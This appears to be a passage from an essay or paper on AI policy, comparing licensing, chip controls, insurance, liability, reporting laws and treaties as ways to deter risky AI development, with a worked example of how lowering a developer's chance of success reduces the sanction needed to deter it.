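Mandatory licensing, chip controls and sabotage can all stop an AI project before it succeeds, as can compulsory insurance if developers need cover before they may begin. Fines, prison and ordinary damages come afterwards. Reporting laws and Weil's damages for near misses fall in between, because they respond to a small accident to prevent a larger one.

Measures that block an act also make punishment more effective. In the earlier illustration, only a sanction above $12.5 billion could deter an actor with a 50% chance of success. If licences and chip controls cut that chance to 5%, a sanction of about $660 million would be enough. A large developer could pay that amount, and it would not be the largest sanction in history.

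A licence backed by chip controls looks like the best basis for deterring companies, with liability for risks the regulator overlooks. A licence without chip controls would stop developers who apply but could miss one who trained a model in secret. Among states, a treaty with inspections would be safer than mutual sabotage but much harder to obtain. Existing American and European laws do not require developers to get permission before training a more powerful model.
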